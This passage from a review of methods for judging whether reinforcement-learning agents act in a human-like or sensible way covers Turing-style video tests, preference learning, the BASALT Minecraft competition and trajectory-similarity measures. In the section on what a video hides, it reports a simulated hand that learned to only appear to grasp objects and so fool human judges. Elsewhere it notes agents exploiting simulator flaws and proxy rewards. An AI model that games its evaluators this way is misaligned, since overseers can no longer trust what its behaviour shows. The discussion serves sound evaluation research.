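Devlin and colleagues report high agreement between the best classifiers and the judges on pairs that include a person. But in each of these pairs, most judges picked the real person, so a classifier that correctly identified the person also agreed with them. Pairs of two agents are a harder test because neither video shows a person, which leaves the judges' opinion as the only standard. No classifier did noticeably better than chance on these pairs. The figures are rough, with only four such pairs in each half of the study, but they are no evidence that the classifiers had learned what looks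 human to people.

The two most accurate classifiers received no images, so they cannot have relied on the same evidence as the judges. They probably learned whatever happened to separate these agents from these players. That is enough to detect agents, but not for a designer to judge whether a new agent looks more human than the old one. The team also advises against using the classifiers as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit their weaknesses.

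### An agent that passed

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tried to build an agent that would pass as human. They watched videos of the symbolic and hybrid agents and noticed three faults that might reveal them as agents: they swung the camera wildly, often ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. The new "reward-shaping" agent was a version of the hybrid agent that lost reward for each of these faults. It could also turn by six different angles, the smallest being 18 degrees, while the older agents could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees.

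The team made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. If it was the finer turning, the judges may have been telling agents from humans partly by their controls, since the human players could turn by any angle with a mouse.

The judges were 192 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Fifty compared people with the symbolic agent, 50 with the hybrid agent and 92 with the new reward-shaping agent. Each judged six pairs, for a total of 1,152 assessments. The median judge picked the person in 83% of pairs against either of the older agents, but in only 50% against the reward-shaping agent.

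Devlin and colleagues had not said exactly what counts as passing. Milani and colleagues propose that an agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. Only the reward-shaping agent passed.

An agent could meet this criterion simply because few people had judged it, since a small study produces a wide interval. The team partly addressed this by repeatedly drawing 50 of the 92 judges at random, and the agent passed every time. A stricter test would set in advance how far from 50% the accuracy may be and require the whole interval to fall within that range.

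The interval for the full group runs from 50% to 50%, but this overstates how precise the result is. A judge with six pairs can only score in steps of one sixth, so the median can easily stay at three out of six. All the judges of an agent also watched the same six pairs, so the result is based on only six videos of that agent, despite the many judges.

### The reasons judges gave

The judges also explained their choices in writing. The researchers categorized 395 explanations from the studies of the hybrid and reward-shaping agents. The most common category was smoothness of movement, which made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a video human-like and about 49% of the reasons for calling one not human-like. Judges also often mentioned whether the character seemed to have a goal and whether it responded sensibly to its surroundings, for example by keeping to the path or collecting useful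 items.

Judges generally described human-like movement as smoother. Those who were right more than 80% of the time tended to associate smooth movement with people, but less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a computer to move perfectly. Milani and colleagues conclude that beliefs about what AI can do affect people's judgements.

A simpler explanation for part of this may be that most of the accurate judges had watched the jerky hybrid agent, for which smoothness was a useful cue. Being right more than 80% of the time meant getting at least five of the six pairs right. At least half the judges of the hybrid agent managed that, but no more than about a quarter of the judges of the reward-shaping agent did. This explanation assumes that the analysis pooled the two groups, as it appears to have done.

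Judges also gave much the same reasons whichever agent they had watched. They kept mentioning jerkiness, though it is a poor way to spot an agent trained not to be jerky. Their explanations probably reflect what people expect of machines more than what the judges detected.

### Robot hands that imitate people

The same kind of test has since spread to robotics. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* introduced a method called macro action quantization (MAQ), which makes an agent more human-like by restricting what it can do. It works in three steps:

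1. Cut recordings of people into short sequences of, for instance, nine consecutive actions.
2. Train a neural network to reduce these to a small set of typical sequences, such as 16, which it can adapt to the situation.
3. Train the agent to choose among these sequences instead of choosing every small movement itself.

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* extends this approach with HiMAQ, which adds a larger set of finer variations. The agent picks a variation, and HiMAQ then finds the typical sequence closest to it.

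Both papers tested their methods with a simulated hand that had to open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a given position or carry a ball to a target. They combined the methods with three existing learning algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD, and tested these algorithms alone. For comparison, they included behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy recorded human actions without a reward.

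The MAQ study had 19 judges, and the HiMAQ study had 22. Each HiMAQ judge watched 24 pairs of videos in which one showed a person and the other an agent.

| Agent | Average task success | Pass rate in the MAQ study | Pass rate in the HiMAQ study |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| SAC | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| Behavioural cloning | 11% | 24% | 24% |
| RLPD | 68% | 24% | 25% |
| MAQ+IQL | 39% | 32% | 32% |
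| MAQ+SAC | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| HiMAQ+SAC | 32% | – | 34% |
| HiMAQ+IQL | 68% | – | 38% |
| HiMAQ+RLPD | 61% | – | 43% |

No agent reached 50%. Both studies also ran a ranking test, in which judges chose the more human-like video from pairs that could contain two agents. The human recordings' win rate in this test provides a second benchmark. In the HiMAQ study, human recordings won 71% of their comparisons, while the best agent, HiMAQ+RLPD, won 54%.

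The gap looked much smaller in the MAQ study, where human recordings won 74% and MAQ+RLPD won 71%. The paper calls these comparable and concludes that the agent can convincingly fool judges. But win rates depend on the opponents, and the MAQ study included the four agents without MAQ, which were easy to beat. In the HiMAQ study's ranking, which included only people and the six MAQ and HiMAQ agents, MAQ+RLPD won 48%. The MAQ study's Turing test also suggests a larger gap, since judges picked the person over MAQ+RLPD in 61% of trials.

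Judges sometimes failed to recognize the human recordings. On the pen task in the MAQ study, only two judges ranked the human video first, while six chose MAQ+IQL and five chose RLPD. A judge in the HiMAQ study mistook a person for a machine because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. People recorded these demonstrations by operating the simulated hand remotely, which makes some movements jerky. The "human" videos therefore show how people move with this equipment, which is not quite how they move their own hands.

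### How precise a pass rate is

In the MAQ study, each of the 19 judges saw each agent once in each of the four tasks, which makes 76 trials per agent. An approximate 95% interval for MAQ+RLPD's pass rate is

0.39 ± 1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 76) = 0.39 ± 0.11

or 28% to 50%. The same formula gives 14% to 34% for RLPD alone. The difference between the two agents is 15 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 30. So MAQ probably made the agent look more human, but the improvement could be tiny or very large.

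The real uncertainty is probably greater. The formula treats the 76 answers as independent, although each judge gave four, and it doesn't account for how the result might change with other clips or a newly trained agent.

The HiMAQ paper does not state the number of trials per agent, but its 22 judges completed 528 trials in total, or about 53 for each of the ten agents if split evenly. On that assumption, the interval for HiMAQ+RLPD runs from 30% to 56%. This includes 50%, so judges may have been unable to tell the agent from a person. It also includes MAQ+RLPD's 37%, so this comparison alone does not show that HiMAQ looks more human than MAQ. HiMAQ did beat MAQ with all three algorithms in both the Turing test and the ranking test, which is some further evidence in its favor. The paper recommends using more judges, a more diverse group of judges and formal significance tests.

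Each of the seven agents that appear in both studies has two pass rates, and these differ by no more than two points. This is odd, because with so few trials, chance alone would normally move most of the rates by several points. The HiMAQ paper does not explain the close match, and it is hard to know how much independent confirmation it provides.

### The five best runs out of 25

For each task, the HiMAQ team recorded 25 runs of every agent and ranked the runs by a score that combined success with human-likeness. The judges saw only clips from the top five, so the pass rates describe each agent's best runs.

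HiMAQ+RLPD succeeded at carrying the ball in only 23% of its runs, or about six in 25. The five clips that judges could see may all have been successes, which would hide how often the agent fails.

The team applied the same rule to all the agents to avoid favouring any of them, but removing failures helps an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time much more than one that succeeds every time. The team also used a human-likeness score to rank and choose the clips before any judge saw them, so the test is weaker evidence of whether people find a typical run human-like.

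Without selection, however, the test would partly measure competence. The human demonstrations were all successful, so a failure strongly suggested that a clip showed an agent. Judges in the MAQ study wrote comments such as "Can't even lift the hammer." A person using the equipment for the first time might also drop the hammer, but the judges saw no such recording. A fairer test could draw clips at random from both people and agents, including failures, and report a separate pass rate for successful runs.

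### Clip length, camera and experience

Short clips give judges less evidence and may not show that an agent wanders in circles or forgets its goal. In the study by Milani and colleagues, the clips of the symbolic agent lasted 8.3 seconds on average and those of the hybrid agent 15.3 seconds. Judges felt less certain about the symbolic agent, and the researchers suspect that the judges had too little time to assess it.

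In the navigation game, the camera can swing when an agent turns, so a judge may also reject an agent because the picture lurches, even if its route was reasonable. Milani and colleagues suggest letting judges move the camera or get in the agent's way. But more interactive tests can also be unreliable. When earlier researchers asked players to identify agents during a game, the results were unreliable because some players concentrated on the game and others on judging.

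Judges' experience with games made no clear difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with action games and with this game together explained at most 6% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers think this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like. They expect experience to matter more in the full game, which includes fighting and teamwork.

The judges also interpreted the question in different ways. It asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One judge rejected a character for making a jump that would injure a real person. Another took a brief bump into a wall as a sign of a distracted human player. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about playing a video game and two were clearly about the real world. The researchers could not tell which interpretation the other 40 used. Bumping into a wall could therefore count for or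 against an agent, depending on the judge.

### Why looking human is not the same as being sensible

All three navigation agents in Milani and colleagues' study took about 12 seconds of game time to reach the target, but only one passed. The researchers deliberately matched these times so that differences in skill would not affect the judgements. The test therefore mostly measured how the agents moved. Avoiding walls has something to do with common sense, as do some of the judges' reasons, such as whether the character seemed to know where it was going. But the task involved no social norms, and the reward already specified the goal.

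A sensible agent can also fail at its task. In the MAQ study, RLPD without MAQ drove the nail in every time, with a single hard blow. MAQ+RLPD tapped the nail several times, as people do, and judges preferred this, but it succeeded in only 56% of its runs. The human demonstrators took 451 steps on average to hammer in the nail, but the task allowed the agents only 200, so moving like a person was a handicap. With a limit of 450 steps, MAQ+RLPD's success rate rose to 72%, still below RLPD's 100%.

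However, some of the judges' objections to RLPD were about more than style. The agent opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand and pulling without a proper grip. One judge wrote that the hand seemed to be "glitching" through the handle. If the agent was relying on a flaw in the simulation, its method would fail on a real door, and the judges' objections would be a useful warning. But they were asked only which video looked human, so their choices do not distinguish a method that would fail on a real door from one that merely looks strange. Asking which behaviour is better, as the studies in the next section do, comes closer to making that distinction.

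### When resemblance is what people want

A test that measures resemblance to people is enough for some purposes, because resemblance is the goal. Game designers want characters that don't break the player's immersion, and Milani and colleagues cite research in which players had more fun against opponents that behaved like people. Designers also want agents that can test an unfinished game the way its future players would. An agent that never bumps into anything would be a poor tester, because it would miss the places where real players get stuck.

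A game character should move like a person in the real world, while an agent that tests the game should play like someone holding a controller. To get a useful pass rate, researchers have to choose one kind of resemblance and tell the judges which one to look for.

People who work alongside agents also need to anticipate what the agents will do, as drivers do with self-driving cars. Milani and colleagues note that game-playing agents that had beaten world champions were much less successful in mixed teams with people, and attribute this to the agents' unusual behaviour. A human-like partner should be easier to predict, but a judge can mistake an agent for a person in a ten-second video without predicting anything it does. To find out whether human-like agents make better partners, researchers would need to have people work with them, then measure how often the people anticipate the agent's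 next move and how well the team does.

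## Asking people which behaviour is better

A judge asked to pick out the human from two videos may reject an agent that moves oddly but does its job well. Researchers who care more about how well the agent does its job can ask which of the two behaved better. The judge's answer is called a pairwise preference. This method suits common sense because people can often tell sensible from senseless behaviour without being able to state the rule. The HiMAQ team's ranking test also asked judges to choose between two videos, but on human-likeness.

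### Recognizing a style without describing it

Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an agent that had to get around two walls to a goal and earned reward for approaching the goal as quickly as possible. It learned the shortest path, bumping into the walls and dragging along them. The researchers wanted it to keep to the middle, as a human player probably would.

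A heavy penalty for being near a wall kept the agent too far from the walls. When the reward for style outweighed the reward for the task, the agent moved to the point farthest from any wall and ignored the goal.

The researchers therefore showed a designer two pieces of the agent's path at a time and asked which was closer to the desired style. A network learned a reward from these choices, and the agent trained on that reward together with the original one. Fifty comparisons were enough for the agent to leave the walls and still reach the goal in reasonable time. The result is weaker evidence that the agent moved as a designer would like, because the researchers played the designer themselves and measured style by the agent's average distance from the nearest wall. They had turned to preferences because that distance did not capture the style.

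Microsoft Research also points out that the designer of a stealth game might want characters to creep along the edges of buildings. A judge therefore cannot decide which path is better without knowing what the path is for.

### How choices become scores

A judge who marks agents out of ten has to decide what a seven means and then stick to it for hundreds of clips. Two judges with the same opinion may still give different marks because one of them is stricter. Neither problem arises when the judge only has to choose between two clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they report this as their experience and give no figures.

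The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each agent gets a score s, and the probability that a judge prefers agent A to agent B is

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Two agents with equal scores each win half the time. A computer program finds the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable.

Suppose 60 judges compare three cleaning robots, A, B and C, and see every pair. Forty of them prefer A to B, and 40 prefer B to C. The scores follow in three steps:

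1. Set C's score to 0, since only differences between scores matter.
2. B beats C by two to one, so B's score is ln 2, or about 0.69.
3. A beats B by two to one as well, so A's score is 0.69 higher again, or about 1.39.

For A against C, the formula gives 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, so the model predicts that 48 of the 60 judges will prefer A. If they do, three numbers are enough to reproduce all the results.

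But if only 20 judges prefer A to C, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 40 votes to 20. The model fits these votes best when all three robots have the same score, as if the judges saw no difference between them.

This can happen even if every judge is consistent. Robot A might handle objects best, B might finish the job most reliably, and C might be the most considerate towards people in the room. If 20 judges rank the robots A, B, C, another 20 rank them B, C, A and the last 20 rank them C, A, B, the votes match those above. Common sense has several parts, and people may weigh them differently, so researchers should check the raw votes before trusting a single scale.

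The scores also don't measure absolute quality. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and the best of the three robots may still clean badly.

### Training an agent on people's choices

Researchers had trained agents on human preferences before 2017, mostly in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues made the method work for deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network. Three processes run side by side:

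1. The agent acts, and a person sees pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
2. A second network learns to predict a reward for every step. The clip's total predicted reward takes the place of s in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the network until the formula predicts the person's choices well.
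3. The agent trains on the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

Motif later applied the same formula to a language model's choices between NetHack messages.

People make mistakes, so the team assumed that 10% of answers were random. The model therefore gives a clip at most a 95% chance of being preferred (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), however much better it is than the other clip. Without this assumption, the model would give a wrong answer on an obvious pair a probability near zero, and fitting that single answer might distort the reward the network learns.

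Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per pair. After 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' own reward functions. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, making about 900 comparisons themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that, in the team's own judgment, a reward formula that took two hours to write produced a less elegant backflip.

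### What a video hides

The simulated hand described earlier, which hovered between the camera and an object and only seemed to grasp it, also comes from this work. The judges chose correctly given what they could see. A hundred more judges would probably have agreed with them, which would have made the measure more reliable but no more valid. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so judges could estimate depth. A second camera or a record of contact between hand and object would also have shown that the hand wasn't grasping anything.

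The hand learned this trick because it was rewarded whenever the judges approved, even if it had fooled them. Judges who only assess a finished agent are less likely to be fooled this way, since the agent has never trained on their mistakes. Researchers who use people's choices for training should therefore also test the agent in another way, such as with a different view.

A viewer also cannot see how hard a robot's joints are working. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalties for large torques (turning forces) from the original robotics tasks. So the close match between human feedback and the original reward functions covers only the visible parts of the behaviour, and a real robot could wear out its motors while looking sensible.

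Short clips don't show what an agent is doing over time. Agents trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level of the Atari game Q*bert, which Christiano and colleagues think may be because short clips of the game are confusing. In an experiment with Pong, they replaced the human judges with a program that had access to the game's score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. These agents played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves, which would look like competent play in a two-second clip.

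### BASALT: four tasks without a reward function

The BASALT competition used pairwise preferences to evaluate agents and let competitors train them however they liked. It ran in 2021 and 2022 and was set in Minecraft, a game where players explore and build in a world made of blocks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the organizers avoided the usual test games. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to do what the designers intended gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven only by curiosity score well. Minecraft has no single goal that an agent could discover just by playing, so the agent has to learn from people what they want.

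Competitors received descriptions in English of four tasks, and no reward function for any of them:

- Find a cave and stop inside it, without digging down from the surface.
- Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it.
- Build an animal pen next to a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it.
- Build a new house in the style of the village and give a brief tour of it.

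A program could check whether water is flowing, but it could hardly judge whether the view is scenic. The two village tasks also told agents not to harm the village, and the 2022 instructions listed examples of harm, such as attacking villagers or taking animals from existing pens. The tasks therefore test norms of conduct, which few other studies of agents do. But the organizers had to state these norms, and common sense is supposed to cover what nobody needs to be told. A stricter test would leave the villagers out of the instructions and measure whether the agent still avoided harming them.

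For each comparison, a judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same Minecraft world and decided which had done it better. The 2021 judges were a small pool of contractors. In 2022 the organizers recruited through Mechanical Turk and accepted only workers who had a strong record and had passed a quiz on Minecraft. Judges had to justify every choice in writing, which helped the organizers find and discard 417 careless answers. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that this left 3,049 comparisons from 65 people. The work took 273 hours, more than five minutes per comparison.

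The organizers computed scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that keeps both an estimate of each agent's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, and the change is larger for a new agent whose skill is still uncertain. To combine the four tasks, the organizers converted each skill estimate x into

z = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

and averaged the results. Here μ is the mean of the estimates on that task and σ their standard deviation. The minimum of 1 matters when all the agents perform almost identically. If σ were 0.1, for example, dividing by it would turn a trivial lead of 0.1 into a full point.

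### Results from BASALT

KAIROS won in 2021 with an average score of 0.67, ahead of teams with 0.61 and 0.55. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, acknowledge that repeating the evaluation might have changed the order of these three. KAIROS's results also varied widely by task. It scored 2.81 on waterfalls but was slightly below average at finding caves and building houses.

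KAIROS also won a separate prize for the most human-like agent. The organizers chose that winner in the same way, except that judges compared human-likeness instead of task success. One shared winner is little evidence about how often the two questions got different answers.

In 2022 the organizers added two people and an agent that acted at random for comparison.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
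|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (runner-up) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organizers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both people scored far higher than every agent on every task, and the runner-up scored closer to the random agent than to either person. The people were experts from the organizing team, so an ordinary player might have scored lower. The scores are for agents from 2022 and cannot be compared with the 2021 scores, because a score depends on which other agents took part.

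GoUp's win shows a limit of judging an agent only by what it does. The team trained networks to recognize things like caves and animals, but wrote much of the rest by hand, including fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. Much of the good sense in its houses therefore came from the programmers. A judge could not know this from the video, and it would matter only in situations the programmers had not planned for.

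Between 28% and 44% of the 2022 comparisons ended in a draw, depending on the task, compared with 80% the year before. A draw can mean that two agents are equally good or that the judge did not compare them carefully. Draws may have fallen because the agents had become easier to tell apart, but Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may instead be the organizers' change of judges.

### Asking more than one question

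The 2022 judges also answered narrower questions about each pair, such as which agent seemed more human-like and which caused less harm. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published these answers and the videos in *BEDD* so that other researchers can compare a new agent with the old ones without repeating all the judging.

The narrower questions provide detail that the overall score does not. GoUp created waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but it was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. A check for flowing water alone would have scored it almost as high as people. On the cave task, GoUp often searched in sensible places but failed to find the cave, which suggests that it could not recognize a cave when it reached one.

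Milani and colleagues recommend using the random agent as a check on the judges. It should do badly on every question except the one about harm, because an agent that achieves nothing also damages very little. Doing little damage would improve the random agent's score for harm but never its overall preference score. The separate scores therefore need to be read together, as with Whittingham's count of surviving cats.

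The team also suggests some easily collected measures for following an agent's progress during training. For instance, the number of right mouse clicks roughly tracks how many blocks a player has placed. They warn against training an agent on such measures, because the agent could easily exploit them.

### Marking fixed scenarios

Abandoning pairs has some advantages when a task has a clear outcome. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, describe a test suite that DeepMind built for agents that follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated three-dimensional room. The most direct test is to let people talk to the agent and see how it does. But this is slow and expensive, and every agent faces different instructions because people say whatever comes to mind. The Standardised Test Suite keeps the human judgement and fixes the situation:

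1. Researchers select scenarios from recordings of two people interacting in the room.
2. They replay the start of a scenario to the agent and give it the original instruction.
3. The agent takes control and finishes the interaction.
4. People watch the recording and mark it as a success or a failure.

An agent's score is the share of scenarios in which it succeeds. One instruction was "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". In one failed attempt the agent picked up the yellow candle instead of the pillow, and in another the agent touched a cushion instead of the candle. People see these mistakes at once, but a programmer would have to anticipate each one to detect it automatically.

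The DeepMind team compared several measures with live evaluation, in which people interacted with the agents in real time. The measures that were easy to run did not predict the live results very well. They included the training loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from its training data, and scripted tasks such as "lift the x", in which a program picks the object and checks for success. The test suite did best, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the live results. That is high enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, although the suite can still rank two similar agents in the wrong order.

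Unlike a BASALT score, a success rate on fixed scenarios does not depend on which other agents are being compared. But nobody answers the agent after the replay ends, so the suite cannot test whether it would accept a correction or ask which candle the speaker meant, both of which are part of behaving sensibly with people.

### Comparing a person's ranking with a reward function's

Human preferences can also test a reward function before anyone trains an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories from best to worst, the reward function ranks the same trajectories by their total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

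(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

One example is a self-driving car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a risky trip that goes well 90% of the time and ends in a crash 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The four options make six pairs. In one of these pairs, the reward function ranks the risky trip above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked.

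| Pair | Person prefers | Reward function prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trip or parked | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| Safe trip or risky trip | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| Safe trip or crash | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| Parked or risky trip | Parked | Risky trip |
| Parked or crash | Parked | Parked |
| Risky trip or crash | Risky trip | Risky trip |

Five pairs agree, one disagrees and there are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

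The disagreement is serious despite the fairly high score. With these rewards, driving earns more on average than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, so a car that could not yet drive safely would learn to set off anyway.

Adding a potential-based reward, described earlier, doesn't change the coefficient as long as all the trajectories start from the same situation. Every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This is correct because the original and shaped reward functions are equivalent.

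A person can rank only a limited number of trajectories. In the small test world that Muslimani and colleagues used, coefficients based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with coefficients based on 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. More complicated worlds may well require more. They also recommend choosing trajectories that differ clearly, because a reward function can look fine if nobody ranks the situations in which it fails.

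### What pictures add to a number

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning took part. The agent's environment was a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as long as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty.

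Each reward function was a list of four numbers, and it was hard to guess from them what an agent would learn. On average, agents trained on (−5, 0, −2.5, 5) spent about 30 of 200 steps not hungry, while agents trained on (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5) spent about one.

Participants saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one that best matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They made four choices under each of three conditions:

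| Information about the reward functions | Share of choices that picked the better one |
|---|---|
| Reward functions alone | 0.65 |
| With the coefficient | 0.93 |
| With the coefficient and a chart | 0.95 |

The coefficient clearly helped. The chart, which showed where each trajectory stood in the two rankings, made no measurable difference to success, since success rates of 0.93 and 0.95 are only about one choice apart. Yet 73% of participants most liked having the coefficient and the chart together. One explained that the chart showed exactly which trajectories the reward function and the expert disagreed about. The two people whose least favourite condition was the coefficient alone found it too condensed.

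The study provides little evidence about common sense, because the researchers derived the "expert" ranking from the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, rather than from a person's judgement. Participants could also do well just by picking the reward function with the higher coefficient. The experiment therefore shows that the coefficient is useful once a good ranking exists, but not whether people would produce such a ranking or agree on it.

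The participants' liking for the chart still makes sense. A chart would probably have helped most with repairing a reward function, which is harder than choosing one and which the study did not ask anyone to do. In the driving example, a reward function that ranked staying parked above the safe trip, but otherwise kept the person's order, would also score 0.67. A car trained on it would never set off, whereas a car trained on the original rewards might set off before it could drive safely. These faults need different repairs, and a chart immediately shows which one a reward function has.

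Videos alone did not help participants much. They could watch all 12 trajectories in every condition, but without the coefficient, more than half chose no better than chance. One participant said that all the information was there but that going through it was hard and slow. A low coefficient indicates that something is wrong, and the chart shows which pair of trajectories is responsible, so the designer can watch two videos instead of 12.

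## Measuring distance from recorded human behaviour

Human judging is slow, and BASALT required 273 hours of it. A program can instead compare thousands of an agent's trajectories with recordings of people doing the same task. The researcher still has to choose what to compare, such as the places the agent visited, the path it took, its small movements or its larger decisions, and each choice leaves some kinds of senseless behaviour undetected.

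### Overlap of visited states

The simplest comparison looks only at where the person and the agent went. Divide the environment into cells, and let H be the set of cells the person visited and A the set the agent visited. The Jaccard index is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J = |H ∩ A| / |H ∪ A|

Suppose a person crossing a building visits 40 cells, an agent on the same errand visits 50, and they have 30 cells in common. Together they visit 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different cells, so the overlap is 30/60 = 0.5.

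Suppose another agent visits exactly the person's 40 cells but moves through them absurdly. It walks halfway to the exit, returns to the start, stands in a doorway for ten minutes and paces the corridor until it happens to reach the end. Its overlap is a perfect 1. An agent that takes an equally short corridor on the other side of the building, and shares only the first and last cells with the person, scores 2/78, or about 0.03.

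### Curiosity and human similarity in four games

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) used the Jaccard index to study agents in video games. They wanted to know whether three objectives that need no task reward would reflect human behaviour:

- Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different screens about equally often.
- Information gain measures how much an agent's experience reveals about what its actions lead to.
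- Empowerment measures how strongly an agent's actions influence what it sees next.

The team recorded seven agents playing three Atari games, Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one trained on the game's reward. The other four each used one of two curiosity methods, which reward an agent for seeing things it cannot yet predict, either with or without the game's reward. In Minecraft, where the task was to chop wood, the team ran only five of the seven agents.

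To measure human similarity, the researchers shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that similar screens counted as the same. They computed the Jaccard index between the screens in recorded human play and all the screens an agent had seen during training. The table gives the correlations across the 26 combinations of agent and game.

| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
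|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward had a correlation of 0.67 with similarity to human behaviour. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend objectives like these over task reward for designing agents that behave like human players.

The evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest, partly because the agent that did nothing scored at or near the bottom on every measure, and a single extreme point can create a strong correlation. The next table gives the correlations within each Atari game, recalculated from the paper's published values without that agent.

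| Game | Human similarity and input entropy: all agents | Without the idle agent | Human similarity and task reward: all agents | Without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In Montezuma's Revenge the finding reverses, and task reward is by far the better predictor of human similarity. The paper warns that the correlations within single games come from too few agents to be statistically significant. The combined correlations use more data, but they include the idle agent four times.

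The similarity score may also be a weak measure of human-like play. The highest score in any game was 0.035. Scores are low partly because each agent produced 100 million frames per Atari game, while the human recordings had about 250,000. In Seaquest, the random agent scored 0.0031, twice as high as the agent trained only on the game's reward, even though the trained agent played much better. An agent that sees more of a game has more chances to reach screens that people also saw, so wide exploration alone probably raises the score. That would also help explain the score's correlation with input entropy.

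Matusch and colleagues tried another measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which accounts for how often each screen appears. With this measure, the correlation between human similarity and task reward fell from 0.67 to 0.26. They also note that they do not know what instructions the human players received. A player told to explore would leave a very different record from one told to win.

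### Distance between paths

To take order into account, a researcher can compare where the person and the agent were at the same moments. If h_t is the person's position at time t and a_t is the agent's, the average distance over T moments is

D = (‖a₁ − h₁‖ + ‖a₂ − h₂‖ + … + ‖a_T − h_T‖) / T

The agent that paced the corridor would now score badly, but so would an agent that took the person's exact route at a different speed. If a person drives down a straight road at 10 metres per second and an agent drives at 15, the agent is 20 metres ahead after four seconds without leaving the lane.

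In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the road users. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They then placed a trained car in recorded traffic and compared its path with that of the human driver it had replaced. The error was 13.33 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.39 metres sideways, so the car mostly followed a human-like route but drove much too fast.

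When the team also trained the policy to stay close to a model of human driving, the errors fell to 5.56 and 1.27 metres, and the average trip took 64 time steps instead of 38. Discounting had led the original policy to finish trips quickly, whereas a person usually just wants to arrive on time.

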